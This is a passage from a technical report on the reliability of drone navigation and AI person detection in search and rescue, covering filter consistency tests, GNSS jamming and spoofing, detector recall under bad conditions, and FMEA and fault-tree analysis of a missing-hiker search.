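Ingenuity still landed within about 5 m of its target because its designers had left a wide stability margin, including tolerance for timing errors. The rule that switches off the camera near the ground also helped. It stopped the false corrections, so the helicopter levelled out and touched down at its planned speed. On Flight 72 the same rule removed the last chance of a correction. A drone's software therefore needs to judge each measurement as it comes in, rather than rely on a fixed rule to ignore or follow the camera.

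### The consistency test

The standard method compares each measurement with the filter's prediction. The software squares the gap between the two and divides it by the variance it expects, a figure that covers the uncertainty of both the prediction and the measurement. For two velocity components with independent errors, the score is

score = (gap₁² ÷ variance₁) + (gap₂² ÷ variance₂).

If the errors are correlated, engineers use the matrix form νᵀS⁻¹ν, where ν is the list of gaps and S is their expected covariance. They then set a threshold above which the software rejects a measurement. With two components and normally distributed errors, a threshold of 9.21 rejects only 1% of sound measurements.

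Delaune gives an example of the test from a research system that JPL developed for a larger Mars helicopter. During an outdoor flight, the laser rangefinder hit the top of a 7-metre street light and gave a height that was far too low. The test rejected the reading, and there was no visible effect on the position estimate. This kind of check also guards against a false lidar altitude like the one behind Amazon's crashes at Pendleton.

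However, it lets fairly large errors through. With a variance of 0.25 for each component, a typical error is 0.5 m/s. If the prediction is exact and the measured velocity is wrong by 1.5 m/s along one axis, the score is 1.5² ÷ 0.25 = 9.0. The measurement passes because the score is below 9.21, even though the error is three times the sideways speed that Ingenuity's landing gear could handle.

Lowering the threshold makes the software throw away more good measurements. Even at 1%, with 30 images a second, it throws one away about every three seconds. Adding up the scores over time is a better remedy. Ten consecutive scores of 9.0 make 90, while the 1% threshold for the sum of ten such tests is about 37.6. An error that passes a single test would therefore fail within a fraction of a second if it persisted, provided the random errors in successive images are independent.

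The test also weakens when features disappear, because the filter loses information and the expected variance grows. If the variance reaches 1.0 for each component, an error of 2.5 m/s, the sideways speed of Flight 71's landing, scores only 6.25 and passes. Once no features remain, there is no camera measurement to test.

A drone can avoid this problem by checking how much information its camera supplies. *Not Losing Your Way* (2026) describes an indicator, calculated from the filter's information matrix, that falls when the visible features are no longer enough to determine the drone's motion. The system responds only after the indicator has stayed low for a while, so brief dips don't trigger it. The drone then adds visual features to its surroundings. This is unlikely to be practical over a burning building, but the indicator alone could still warn the operator.

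### Smoke, snow, darkness and treetops

On Earth, smoke and darkness can hide the ground, and fresh snow can cover its texture, leaving a camera with as little to track as the Martian sand did. Water has features to track, but they move, so a drone hovering over a flooded street may follow drifting debris as if it were fixed to the ground.

Camera-based navigation can, unexpectedly, fail more often above a forest than inside it. In *ForVis*, Kiani, Ataei and colleagues (2026) recorded twelve short drone flights over a meadow, above a forest canopy and beneath it. They ran the data from each of two cameras through seven open-source navigation programs three times, for 504 runs in all. About 20% of the runs above the canopy failed, compared with about 1% of those beneath it. Trunks and branches provided plenty of corners to track, while the treetops had the fewest trackable features of the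 three settings.

Most of the 32 failed runs produced misleading output, which matters for a rescue team. In 21, the program produced a path less than 0.7 times or more than 1.5 times the true length, and in seven the path strayed far off for a while. Only three runs ended because the program itself failed. The failure rate also differed by camera. It was 10% with one camera and 3% with the other, which had a wider view and a higher frame rate. The runs were replays, so no aircraft had to fly by the wrong estimates, and the flights covered less than 200 m each.

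Even successful runs under the trees drifted, typically by 1.9 to 3.1% of the distance flown with the better camera, though the researchers had only a rough reference to measure against. At 2%, the drone in the hiker search would be about 20 m off after flying one kilometre-long strip. According to Delaune, Ingenuity's worst early drift was 38.5 m on a 625 m flight over steep ground. It did no harm because the velocity estimate stayed accurate. In the hiker search, the same drift would be more than half the width of a strip.

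Thermal cameras help in smoke and darkness. Stone, Petersen and Peterson (2026), in *Real-Time Thermal-Inertial Odometry on Embedded Hardware for High-Speed GPS-Denied Flight*, flew a drone at 30 m/s using a thermal camera, an inertial unit and several minor sensors, with drift below 2% over kilometre-scale flights. They warn that thermal images lose contrast over snow, in rain and on wet ground, where everything is at nearly the same temperature. This matters in firefighting, where the scene is often soaked. The camera also delivers no valid images for 0.25 to 1 second each time it recalibrates itself. At 8 m/s, the hiker drone would fly up to 8 m on inertial data alone during that gap.

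The image processing in that system is conventional, because the researchers judged neural networks too slow for the onboard computer. They trained a small one, however, to correct the barometer, whose height reading rose by more than 15 m at high speed. Without this correction, a drone holding a set height would respond by flying lower.

Radar also passes through smoke and fog, but realistic tests are hard to arrange. *Radar-Inertial Odometry For Computationally Constrained Aerial Navigation* (2026) reports a comparison of radar and camera navigation in artificial fog. The researchers had to carry the drone by hand because its propellers blew the fog away.

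A German competition provides the best evidence of how far complete systems can fly without satellite navigation. Nine European teams had to fly a 9 km course below 25 m, through fields, woods and built-up areas, and past water sprayed from a fire engine. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients*, by the winning team (Werner, Čapek and colleagues, 2025), reports that only three teams flew further than 100 m autonomously. For most teams, the hardest part was getting reliable motion estimates on board.

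The winners limited drift by matching lidar outlines of trees and buildings to an existing height map. On a 1.3 km forest flight, this cut the typical position error from 53 m to 7 m. On two other flights, where drift was already below 10 m, the correction slightly increased the error. These figures are approximate because the researchers had to reconstruct the true path from landmarks in the footage. The only learned model used in the competition flights was the program that recognised the waypoint flags.

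Another approach is to favour routes over textured areas, where the aircraft has visual features to track. *Perception-Aware Autonomous Exploration in Feature-Limited Environments* (2026) describes a route planner that does this and kept the position error below 1.1 m in six real trials. A search drone can't always avoid areas with few features, because the missing hiker may be lying in a snowfield.

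### Jammed and false satellite signals

Most rescue drones have satellite navigation, which complements the camera well. Above the canopy, where camera navigation failed most often, Kiani and colleagues' corrected satellite positions were usually good to about 2 cm. Under the trees, the noise in those positions rose to 1.6–2.8 m, but the camera had plenty to track there. City streets and mountains also block the signals (*ROVO*, 2026). Losing the signals above the treetops is worse, because the camera may be unable to take over.

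Someone can cause such a loss on purpose by jamming. A transmitter drowns out the faint satellite signals with radio noise, and the receiver either stops producing positions or reports poor reception. The operator can see both signs. Spoofing, which means transmitting false satellite signals, causes a misleading output instead.

An attack that moves the reported position by 50 m in one second would fail the consistency test at once, because the inertial unit registered no such movement. An attacker who moves it slowly can stay below the threshold. Suppose the false position drifts sideways at 0.2 m/s, the receiver reports once a second, and the filter closes a tenth of the gap between its estimate and the report each time. The gap then settles at 2 m (0.2 ÷ 0.1). With an expected variance of 4 m², each report scores 1.0 and passes easily. After five minutes the estimate has moved by 58 m.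 If the drone is following a planned line, the autopilot steers it about the same distance the other way, into the next strip, while the map shows it on course.

Other sensors can reveal the attack, within limits. A steady creep involves almost no acceleration, so the inertial unit barely detects it. The camera measures speed over the ground, but at 8 m/s a 2% drift is 0.16 m/s, nearly as large as the creep itself. Matching the terrain to a height map is more useful because it gives a position that does not drift, so the gap between that position and the false one grows until the software can detect it.

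Two antennas can reveal false satellite signals whether the attack is fast or slow. Real signals arrive from satellites all over the sky, so the delay between the antennas differs from one satellite to the next. False signals from a single transmitter all come from the same direction and show the same delay. These differences are harder to measure on a small drone because the antennas sit close together, and an attacker with several transmitters could imitate the real pattern.

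Werner and colleagues' flights support the case for map matching, although nobody was attacking them and they used no satellite signals. In one test they deliberately gave the software a starting position 32 m from the true one, and map matching had reduced the error to about 4 m by the end. In the competition, the compass gradually drifted by up to 30 degrees, and the system corrected for that too wherever it had enough trees or buildings to match, but over open fields it had too few.

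By the time a check exposes a false position, the drone may have been off course for a while. In the five minutes of the example, it covers 2.4 km, or more than two strips of the hiker search. The software should therefore store the time when the independent sources last agreed and mark everything searched since then as unconfirmed.

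## Missed people and false alarms in aerial search

An exact record of a drone's flight path can greatly overstate how much ground it searched. A strip of woodland counts as searched only if the detector would probably have reported a person lying there. That probability depends on the drone's height, the light, the person's clothing, the branches and the images used to train the detector.

### From a frame to boxes and scores

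A typical detector starts by shrinking the frame to a fixed size, often 640 pixels across. A neural network then runs the image through many layers of small filters. The first layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers respond to combinations of them, such as a head next to a pair of shoulders. The network outputs a box, a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1 at each of thousands of positions. Conventional code then discards every box with a score below a chosen threshold. If several remaining boxes cover the same object, it keeps the one with the highest score.

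Suppose the detector gives the missing hiker a score of 0.35 and a warm boulder a score of 0.5. A threshold of 0.6 hides both, and a threshold of 0.3 shows both. No threshold shows the hiker without the boulder, so whoever picks it has to accept either a missed detection or a false alarm.

Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, measured the trade-off between missed people and false alarms using YOLO11n, a small standard detector that they trained on photographs from mountain search exercises. At places absent from the training data, the detector found 45% of the people with a strict threshold and raised 0.87 false alarms per image. A looser threshold increased the share found to 53% but nearly doubled the false alarms, to 1.68 per image.

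A score of 0.7 means a 70% chance that the box is right only if the detector is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) set thresholds for three detectors by the same rule on the same photographs, and got 0.45, 0.65 and 0.99. A box that scored 0.7 would reach the operator's screen with the first two detectors but not with the third.

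### General-purpose detectors seen from above

NASA's Aerial AId project tried ready-made detectors from the YOLO family, whose training images mostly show everyday objects from ground level. Slagel and colleagues report that the software failed to recognise people from the air, repeatedly labelled the metal roof of a barn as a "bench", and also reported a giraffe. A detector can only assign labels from its list, so it used the label of the ground-level object that looked most similar. An operator will dismiss a giraffe at once, but will see no sign on the screen that the detector has missed a person.

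Labels also flickered between "kite" and "person" several times within a short period as the drone flew in a straight line past a camping scene. Both boxes were implausibly large for the drone's height. The network works in pixels and doesn't account for the distance to the ground. On the hiker drone, where each thermal pixel covers about 11 cm, a box 100 pixels long would mean a person 11 m tall. Conventional code could use the drone's height to reject such a box, and NASA planned a check of this kind.

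When a standing person signalled for help, the label alternated between "standing" and "laying", because the model had never learned a label for signalling. Responders told the project that the number of patients is the most important fact about a scene, and NASA hoped to use posture as a first clue to who needs care. Someone waving at the drone could therefore be mistaken for a casualty who cannot move. NASA's unfinished display design also grouped signalling with standing and walking under a green box, the triage colour for people who need little immediate care. Even a correct label could have made a call for help look less urgent.

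### Test images from the same flights

Retraining on aerial images improves a detector, but it is easy to overestimate by how much. NASA's retrained models did better, yet their test images came from the same flight campaign, aircraft and location as their training images. Slagel and colleagues had properly separated the training and test frames, but still described the result as "interpolation rather than extrapolation". The models' performance in a new place remained largely unknown.

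Venkat and Anjali tested a very small detector of their own on HIT-UAV, a public set of 2,898 thermal images from drones. The set's published division puts frames from the same recordings into both training and testing, and with it the detector found 32.7% of the people. When they kept the test recordings entirely out of training, it found 12.3% at the same false-alarm target. They call this comparison exploratory because they had chosen some settings using images that later served as test images, and they had to infer from file numbers which frames belonged together. They also found that in one copy of HERIDAL, the set of mountain-search photographs, 66 of the 103 test images were exact duplicates of training images.

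A detection threshold chosen at one location may not suit another. When YOLO11n's threshold was set at one location to allow one false alarm per image, the detector produced between 1.7 and 3.1 per image elsewhere, depending on the training run. An agency that tunes its detector at a training ground should expect more false alarms than it planned for when it searches other places.

Both researchers work for Numberz.ai, which funded the study, but their results were unfavorable to the company's detector. On thermal images from recordings kept out of training, the detector found 10.4% of the people, while YOLO11n found 54.5% with slightly fewer false alarms.

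### Half-hidden and distant people

*NOMAD* (Russell Bernal, Scheirer and Cleland-Huang, 2023) describes a test set that records how much of each person the camera can see, which few others do. NASA used the set to train its posture detector. One hundred actors walked, lay down and hid behind obstacles at 12 locations, including farms, a quarry and a lake shore. A drone filmed each actor from five positions, the nearest 10 m away horizontally and 10 m up, and the furthest 90 m away and 90 m up. Annotators drew a box around the actor in 42,825 frames and recorded the visible share of the body on a ten-step scale.

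Three detectors with ordinary ground-level training did much worse as distance grew, and even at 10 m their scores dropped sharply as more of the body was hidden. In *Psych-Occlusion*, Russell Bernal, Cleland-Huang and Scheirer (2024) trained a detector on aerial images of 80 of the actors and tested it on ten others. They judged its performance "too poor" whenever less than half of the body was visible and the drone was beyond its nearest position. A training method based on human search results helped at 70 m but not at 90 m.

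These scores are mean average precision, which summarises a detector's performance over all thresholds. They show where detection is weak, but not what share of missing hikers a drone would report at the threshold it uses in flight. They may also overstate performance on new terrain, because the researchers split the images into training and test sets by actor, not by location. With 100 actors at 12 locations, most test actors must have shared a location with a training actor.

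People are slow at the same task. Russell Bernal and colleagues asked online workers to find the person in each image. The workers knew that every image contained somebody, but they too did worse as distance and cover increased. They took about 18 seconds to search each 2,500 m² of ground in images taken from 30 m. At that pace, one person would need two hours to check the hiker's square kilometre, which the drone photographs in about half an hour.

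Venkat and Anjali used real footage to measure how height affects detection. Their camera recorded frames 3,840 pixels wide, so shrinking a frame to 640 pixels wide makes each person in it six times smaller. The alternative is to cut the frame into 24 full-resolution tiles and run the detector on each, which takes 24 times the computation. The table gives the share of samples in which a walking person was among YOLO11n's 16 highest-scoring boxes. This measure is generous because a score threshold in real use might remove some of those boxes.

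| Height | Samples | Whole frame, shrunk | 24 tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117.5 m | 109 | 1.8% | 91.7% |
| 89.2 m | 8 | 37.5% | 87.5% |
| 60.3 m | 26 | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| 9.3 m | 52 | 69.2% | 3.8% |

The tiles worked best at the greatest height and almost never worked at 9 m, probably because the training photographs were taken from high up and nobody in them appeared that large. A drone that descends to inspect a possible find could therefore stop detecting it, unless its software changes the tile setting on the way down.

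The walker wore red on pale gravel. Results were far worse for a person who stayed still in ordinary, earth-coloured clothes, whether lying in the open at 117 m, sitting by a tree at 90 m or half under branches at 60 m. With the best YOLO11n settings, that person was among the top 16 boxes in 0 to 7.5% of samples. With a bright vest, the figure rose to as much as 100% at 90 m and 95% at 60 m. An injured hiker in a brown jacket is much closer to the worst case than to the best. However, the clips differed in more than clothing, and all the footage comes from two afternoons at one site, so these figures don't establish a general recall.

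### Dusk, smoke and disguise

HERIDAL's photographs show wilderness from high up in clear daylight. Another common test set, SARD, shows actors playing injured or lost people, filmed from lower down. Vinaykumar and Kamasani altered images from both sets to imitate bad conditions and ran three detectors of different designs on them. They kept the thresholds they had set on clear images, as a drone in the field would. The table gives the range of recall across the three detectors under the strongest version of each effect.

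| Condition | HERIDAL | SARD |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 75–79% | 88–89% |
| Sun glint on water | 61–68% | 63–67% |
| Smoke | 15–41% | 30–39% |
| Dust | 7–10% | 5–16% |
| Rain | 0.3–6% | 78–86% |
| Low light | 0% | 0% |

The strongest low-light setting leaves 4.5% of the light, which corresponds to a dim dusk exposure, not full darkness. Even with a third of the light left, the three detectors found only 45%, 5% and 0% of the people in HERIDAL. The simulation may be too harsh, because a real camera would partly compensate with a longer exposure, which adds blur, or more amplification, which adds noise.

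The two rain figures are hard to compare because the simulated streaks are much longer relative to the people in HERIDAL than in SARD. Streak length depends on image width, and HERIDAL's images are about six times as wide as SARD's, although the people in both are mostly of similar size in pixels.

On 300 real night photographs, one detector found 2 of 759 people. The photographs showed city scenes very unlike the detector's training images, so darkness explains only part of the failure. Extra training on darkened images raised recall at the darkest simulated setting from zero to between 6% and 19%, but on the real night photographs the detector found only 4 of 759 people. The study comes from a high school, but its code and all its results are public, so others can rerun the test.

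In the dark, some of the detector's boxes disappeared, while most of those that remained stayed on the right person. An operator therefore sees the same empty frame whether the field is empty or the detector has stopped working. Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out that a drone can cheaply measure ambient light and warn its operator.

Thermal cameras don't need daylight, but YOLO11n missed nearly half of the people in thermal images, with a recall of 54.5%. *Real-Time On-Drone Hyperspectral Anomaly Detection for Wilderness Search and Rescue* (2026) illustrates the limits of thermal imagery with pictures from a 2025 search near Mekoryuk, Alaska. It proposes a hyperspectral camera, which records many narrow bands of light and can reveal artificial materials that look natural in an ordinary photograph.

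A suspect hiding from the police may try to make the detector miss them. Researchers have designed printed patterns that make detectors overlook the person or vehicle carrying them, and some have worked on aerial images. These patterns tend to work less well when the height, angle or light changes, and a pattern made for one detector may fail against another. This threat mainly concerns police work, because a lost hiker wants to be found.

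### What an empty search is worth

Test sets leave out people who are completely hidden, because annotators can only mark people they can see. Every annotated frame in NOMAD, for example, shows at least part of the actor. In a real search, branches may hide a hiker from the camera. If a detector finds 80% of visible people, but half of the places where the hiker could be lying are out of view, the chance of detecting her is 40% (0.8 × 0.5).

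As in the earlier example, a sector that starts with a 60% chance of containing the missing person still has a 47% chance after an empty search with a detection probability of 40%. A commander who mistakes the 80% for the detection probability gets (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4), or 23%. If two other sectors split the remaining 40% equally before the search, she will now put each at 38% and move the ground team to one of them, although its true chance is 26%.

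A second flight along the same lines would help less than an independent search, because any branches that hid the hiker on the first flight would probably hide her again. If the two flights were independent, another empty result would lower the chance from 47% to 35%. If half of the possible places stayed out of sight on both flights, it would fall only to 44%. Flying from another direction or changing the camera angle would bring some of the missed ground into view.

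### The cost of false alarms

At five frames a second, the hiker search produces roughly 10,000 frames. The camera covers the hiker's position for about seven seconds, or 35 frames, but suppose she is visible through the branches in only five. At 80% recall, the detector reports her in four of those. Even if only 1% of the other frames cause a false alarm, that adds about 100. So only 4 of the roughly 104 alarms, just under 4%, are real.

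A stricter threshold might cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1% and recall to 40%. The operator could then check the resulting twelve alarms, two of them real, much more easily. But the detector would flag the hiker in only two frames instead of four, and if she were visible through the branches in just one frame, it would be more likely than not to miss her.

Measured false-alarm rates can be far higher than 1%. At the strict threshold, YOLO11n's 0.87 false alarms per image would add up to 8,700 over 10,000 frames. The operator might see fewer separate alerts, because one rock can trigger the detector in frame after frame, and software can merge alarms that fall on the same spot on the ground if the drone's position estimate is accurate. Venkat and Anjali also compared successive thermal frames, which cut their own detector's false alarms from 0.20 to 0.11 per frame without clearly changing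 recall.

Another remedy, tested in the same study, is to have a separate neural network, meant to run on a ground computer, rescore small cut-outs of YOLO11n's 16 best candidates. This raised recall from 45% to 54%. False alarms also fell, but too unevenly across locations to count as a real improvement. Sending the cut-outs at two frames a second takes about 2.5 megabits per second of radio capacity for each drone.

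### Searches for real people

Search teams spend hours checking drone footage by eye, a job they call "squinting". In *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR*, Manzini and Murphy (2023) tested whether software could help in the search for Patricia Wu-Murad, a hiker missing in forested mountains. Their detector had found 84% of the people in the test images of the HERIDAL dataset. Venkat and Anjali recount that neither this detector nor a program that looks for unusual colours or shapes produced a useful lead from 18,759 frames of the search. The detector failed to spot members of the search team and labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people.

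*Improving Drone Imagery For Computer Vision/Machine Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue* (Murphy and Manzini, 2023) adds that four of the images went to search teams. It contrasts the case with a successful search in Poland, where the missing hiker could walk, had a normal posture and was in an open area. Wu-Murad was presumed injured, and dirt and leaves would probably have covered her.

A 2026 study by Nathan and colleagues, summarised by Venkat and Anjali, used colour images from a police search over forest, taken from about 300 m up. Less than 3.5% of the alarms from anomaly-detection programs were real, close to the 4% in the example above. A YOLO detector trained to recognise people also failed.

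The best-known success is from Monviso, a 3,841 m peak in the Italian Alps, where Nicola Ivaldo, a 64-year-old climber, disappeared in September 2024. According to ExplorersWeb's *AI Solves the Mystery of Missing Italian Climber*, clues from his phone led rescuers to 183 hectares of the north face. On 29 July 2025, drones took 2,600 pictures in five hours, and software analysed them in an afternoon. It flagged a cluster of red pixels, which turned out to be the helmet on Ivaldo's body.

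People did much of the work. In NDTV's *Hiker Missing For Nearly A Year Found After AI Spots His Helmet*, the drone pilot Saverio Isola explains that the software marked several suspicious spots. After a delay for rain and fog, the team got up at 4 a.m. and flew a drone back to check the red pixels. Because somebody examined each spot, false alarms took up time but did not mislead the team.

The software picked out an unusual colour, which conventional statistics can do without a neural network, so the find does not show that it can recognise a person. The conditions also helped. A red helmet stands out on a mountain face, much as the bright vest did in Venkat and Anjali's footage. The team also took about one picture for every 700 m² on the map, whereas a thermal frame in the hiker search covers about 3,800 m². Successes are also more likely to make the news, so a few celebrated finds do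 not show how often such software fails.

Airborne optical sectioning, which Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber tested in 2021, has produced the strongest results for finding people under trees. The drone takes thermal images from many points along its path, and conventional software combines them so that the ground stays sharp while the branches above it blur. A small neural network then detects people in the combined image. Venkat and Anjali report that the method found 38 of 42 hidden people in 17 field experiments, with one false alert on the planned routes. But the drone flew at 1 m per second and about 35 m up, and eight flights covered only about six hectares. At that rate, searching the hiker's square kilometre would take more than 130 flights, so the method suits a few places that a faster search has already identified.

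## Analysing the missing-hiker search by functions and parts

The hiker search can fail in ways other than a missed detection, and engineers have three established methods for listing them before a flight. Functional hazard assessment starts with what the system must do, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the parts that do it, and fault tree analysis starts with a loss and traces its causes. All three were developed before today's neural networks and rely on some assumptions that fit those networks badly.

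### Functions that are lost, wrong or late

In a functional hazard assessment, engineers take each function in turn and ask what happens if the system loses it, performs it wrongly or performs it late. They can do this before anyone has chosen a drone, because the questions concern only what the system has to achieve.

The effect of a failure in the function "locate" depends on how it fails. If the drone loses its position estimate, the autopilot stops the search, the operator sees a warning, and the commander knows which strips are still unsearched. If the estimate is wrong, the drone misses ground that the map shows as searched. If the estimate is half a second late, the drone has moved 4 m in the meantime. This delay hardly matters at a height of 60 m, but it could make the drone hit a branch during a descent.

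Lateness is easy to overlook in the function "recognise". Suppose the camera takes five frames a second and the detector can process only four. The rest queue up, and after ten minutes the detector is working on an image two minutes old. The drone has flown 960 m since then. If the software marks the find at the drone's current position, the ground team goes to the wrong place. The fault is in the conventional code around the learned model, which recognised the hiker correctly.

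Engineers then rate how bad each outcome is. The usual scale for airliners runs from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic" and measures harm to the aircraft and to people. A missed hiker would probably get the mildest rating on this scale, because the drone lands undamaged and hurts nobody. A rescue service therefore has to rate harm to the mission separately.

The rating also depends on when the failure happens. In *Dynamic Risk Assessment of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles (UAVs)*, Chowdhury (2023) analysed drone missions phase by phase, from preparation to landing, and tailored the work to a Canadian company that collects farm images and looks for methane leaks. The thesis also lists planning failures, including a route that misses necessary waypoints. If somebody planned 14 strips for the hiker search instead of 15, the drone would leave a strip unsearched even if it flew the route perfectly.

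### From each part to its effects

For an FMEA, engineers write down how each part can fail, what happens next, how that affects the mission, and how someone would detect the failure. A motor can fail in well-known ways, such as stopping, overheating or vibrating. A neural network has nothing that wears out, so engineers need another way to think of its failures. They can borrow one from the hazard and operability study, a method from the chemical industry in which a team applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to each step of a process.

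Seven prompts suit the outputs of learned models: absent, wrong, late, frozen, unstable, overconfident, and plausible but false. A frozen output stays the same when the scene changes, and an unstable one keeps changing even though the scene is nearly constant. An overconfident output has a confidence score far higher than its accuracy justifies. A plausible but false output fits the scene well enough to pass a quick look. The prompts also work for conventional parts.

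| Priority | Part | Prompt | Failure and effect | What could reveal it in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Person detector (learned) | Wrong | It reports nobody in frames that show the hiker's legs, and the team goes elsewhere. | Nothing on the screen |
| High | Person detector (learned) | Absent | The program stops but the video continues, so the wood looks empty. | A "detector running" signal with every frame |
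| High | Person detector (learned) | Unstable | The hiker's box appears in every other frame. The display hides boxes that last less than three frames. | A list of the boxes it hides |
| High | Scene-report writer (learned) | Plausible but false | It writes that the drone searched the whole square, though it missed two strips. | The flight log |
| High | Thermal camera (conventional) | Frozen | The same picture repeats for ten seconds while the drone passes over 80 m of wood. | A check that successive frames differ |
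| High | Position estimate (conventional) | Wrong | It drifts by 30 m and leaves a gap between two strips. | An independent position source |
| Medium | Height estimate (conventional) | Wrong | The drone flies 30 m too low and hits a treetop. | A height sensor of another type |
| Medium | Detector's image queue (conventional) | Late | A marker appears far from the hiker. | The time stamp on the image |
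| Medium | Battery gauge (conventional) | Wrong | It reads 30% when the cold battery is nearly empty, and the drone comes down in the trees. | The battery's voltage under load |
| Medium | Motor arm (mechanical) | Absent | The arm folds, one corner loses its lift, and the drone falls. | A check before take-off |
| Low | Person detector (learned) | Overconfident | It gives a boulder a score of 0.97, and the team walks there for nothing. | A closer look by the drone |
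| Low | Phone link (conventional) | Absent | The operator's picture goes black. | The black screen |

The ranking of the twelve failures follows the three questions about severity, frequency and the chance of noticing in time. "High" means the failure could lead to the hiker's death and an operator would normally see no sign of it. A collision with a treetop ranks lower because everyone then knows that the rest of the wood is still unsearched. Nobody has the data to rank the failures more finely.

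If the detector stops, its output is misleading unless the screen shows that it has stopped. A status signal would be a simple fix, and a frame comparison would be a simple way to catch a frozen camera, but there is no similarly simple check for a missed hiker.

The priorities also depend on the drone and the place. A lost link should get a low priority only if the drone can get home without it. In July 2025 a police drone in Taylor, Michigan, crashed on its way to a kidnapping call. According to FOX 2 Detroit's *Taylor police drone crashes, department says online video is fake*, the drone lost contact with its pilot and did not reconnect within 120 seconds. The manufacturer traced the crash to a rare communication failure between the battery and the drone.

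### Why engineers should not multiply the scores

Many FMEAs rank failures by a "risk priority number". Engineers score severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three scores. Suppose a folding motor arm over a busy street scores 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 9 for detection, while the warm boulder scores 3, 10 and 6. Both failures get 180, even though the motor arm can kill a passer-by and the boulder delays a team by twenty minutes.

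The scores are ordinal, meaning that they show order but not distance, so a severity of 10 is worse than a 5 but not necessarily twice as bad. If the team changed its scale to score a short delay as 4 instead of 3, the boulder would rise to 240 and overtake the motor arm. If a delay scored 2, the boulder would fall to 120. Both scales put a delay below a death, so neither is more correct, but they rank the boulder and the motor arm in opposite orders.

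Multiplying the scores also hides large differences in frequency. On a typical occurrence scale, a failure with a score of 8 may be a couple of hundred times as common as one with a score of 4, but the product only doubles when the other scores are equal. The car industry's 2019 FMEA handbook replaced the product with a lookup table that gives most weight to severity. Engineers who have real probabilities can multiply those, because a 20% chance is twice a 10% chance.

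### A motor arm that folded over a street

Mechanical failures belong on the list even when the analysis is mainly about AI. At about 4.23 a.m. on 1 June 2026, a British police drone fell from about 116 m onto a residential street in West Bridgford, Nottinghamshire, during a search for suspects. UKNIP (2026) reports the findings that the Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) published in November. The drone was a DJI Matrice 300 weighing more than 7 kg. Its four motor arms fold for transport and lock with threaded collars.

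About four minutes into the flight, the controller displayed a warning to land and check the arms. The pilot turned the drone back. Nine seconds later the controller displayed a propulsion fault, and the drone spun out of control because its rear right arm had folded. The crash injured nobody, but the AAIB warned that it could have killed someone.

The warning was accurate but came too late. The drone was 355 m from its pilot and would have needed 15 seconds to get back, even at 23 m/s, roughly its top speed. Only a check on the ground could have caught the fault in time. The pilot had positioned the arms at the start of his shift, but the force's checklist did not require him to confirm the locks before every flight. The checklist now requires this, with a second person repeating the check when one is available.

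The failure had happened before. In November 2021, a Matrice 300 fell to the ground in Chester at the start of an aerial search after one of its motor arms folded. AAIB (2022) said the arm appeared not to have been locked correctly. UKNIP counts two more cases from that year. The evidence for one of them, in Gloucestershire, is weaker, because AAIB said the damage suggested an unlocked arm but was not conclusive. Still, anyone compiling an FMEA for this model after 2021 had good reason to include the arm locks.

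The table gives the arm only a medium priority because a drone that falls in a wood at night is unlikely to hit anyone. Over a street, the arm should have top priority. Even much lighter drones can do serious harm. In August 2025, a Kent Police drone weighing about 4 kg struck an overhead cable that its pilot had not spotted and seriously injured a child's hand, according to UKNIP's *Child Injured by Police Drone After Pilot Misses Overhead Cable*.

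A worn part can also corrupt the software's data. In March 2025, one of 540 drones in a swarm over Durham climbed to 196 m and left its permitted area, and its motors then cut out automatically. The AAIB reports that vibration, possibly from a worn motor, had caused wrong position and altitude estimates. An FMEA that listed only "motor stops" would have missed this failure.

FMEA usually covers one failure at a time, but many accidents require two. In December 2025, during a night search for a missing person at Willington, County Durham, a drone with a low battery began to fly home automatically. AAIB (2026) records, largely from the operator's account, that someone cancelled the return and flew the drone manually, and that it then had a collision. An FMEA would list the low battery and the cancelled return separately, so engineers need a fault tree to connect them.

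### Working back from "sector reported clear, hiker inside"

A fault tree begins with a loss, called the top event. Engineers ask what could cause it, then what could cause each of those causes, until they reach events whose probability they can estimate. Causes that are each enough on their own are joined by an OR gate, while an AND gate joins causes that must occur together.

For the hiker search, the top event is "sector reported clear, hiker inside". We assume she is in the sector. Any of five events can cause the top event, so an OR gate joins them. The probabilities are invented, and each applies if the earlier steps succeeded.

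| Event | Chance at this step | Share of all searches lost here |
|---|---|---|
| The drone does not cover her position | 5% | 5.0% |
| Branches hide her from the camera | 20% | 19.0% |
| She is visible but the detector misses her | 20% | 15.2% |
| The alert gets lost on its way to the operator | 1% | 0.6% |
| The operator dismisses the alert | 5% | 3.0% |
| **Total** | | **42.8%** |

Adding the five chances gives 51%, which is too high because it counts some searches twice, such as one in which the drone misses her position and branches would have hidden her anyway. If the events are independent, the chance that none of them happens is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.572. The search fails in about 43% of cases, although no single step fails more than 20% of the time. If the commander started with a 60% chance that the hiker was in the sector, a "clear" report should lower it only to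 39%.

The tree also shows which improvements would help most. A perfect radio link would cut the total from 42.8% to 42.2%. A perfect detector would cut it to 28.5%, so an agency that bought one would still lose more than a quarter of the hikers it flew over or near. A camera that could see through every branch would have the same effect.

Backups add AND gates. Suppose the operator also watches the thermal video and spots 30% of the visible people. The hiker then goes unseen only if the detector and the operator both miss her, and the chance of that is 0.2 × 0.7, or 14%. The total chance of failure falls to about 39%. The real gain would be smaller because a half-hidden person is hard for both to see, so their misses are partly a common-cause failure.

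Under an OR gate, dependence between failures lowers the total probability of failure instead. If dusk makes the detector miss people and also makes the operator dismiss alerts, the two failures tend to happen in the same searches, so the total is somewhat below 43%. Wrongly assuming independence is therefore most harmful where a design relies on backups. Fault trees also represent the timing of commands and feedback poorly, which a control-based analysis handles better.

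### Why a detector has no single failure rate

The least reliable number in the tree is the detector's 20%. Engineers can estimate a motor's failure rate from many copies of it running under similar loads. Devoid and Middendorf, in *System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems*, argue that the probability of a misclassification is hard to determine, and that a slight change in operating conditions can greatly alter a model's success rate. Both work for a safety consultancy that sells such analyses, but the recall figures from simulated smoke and low light support their argument.

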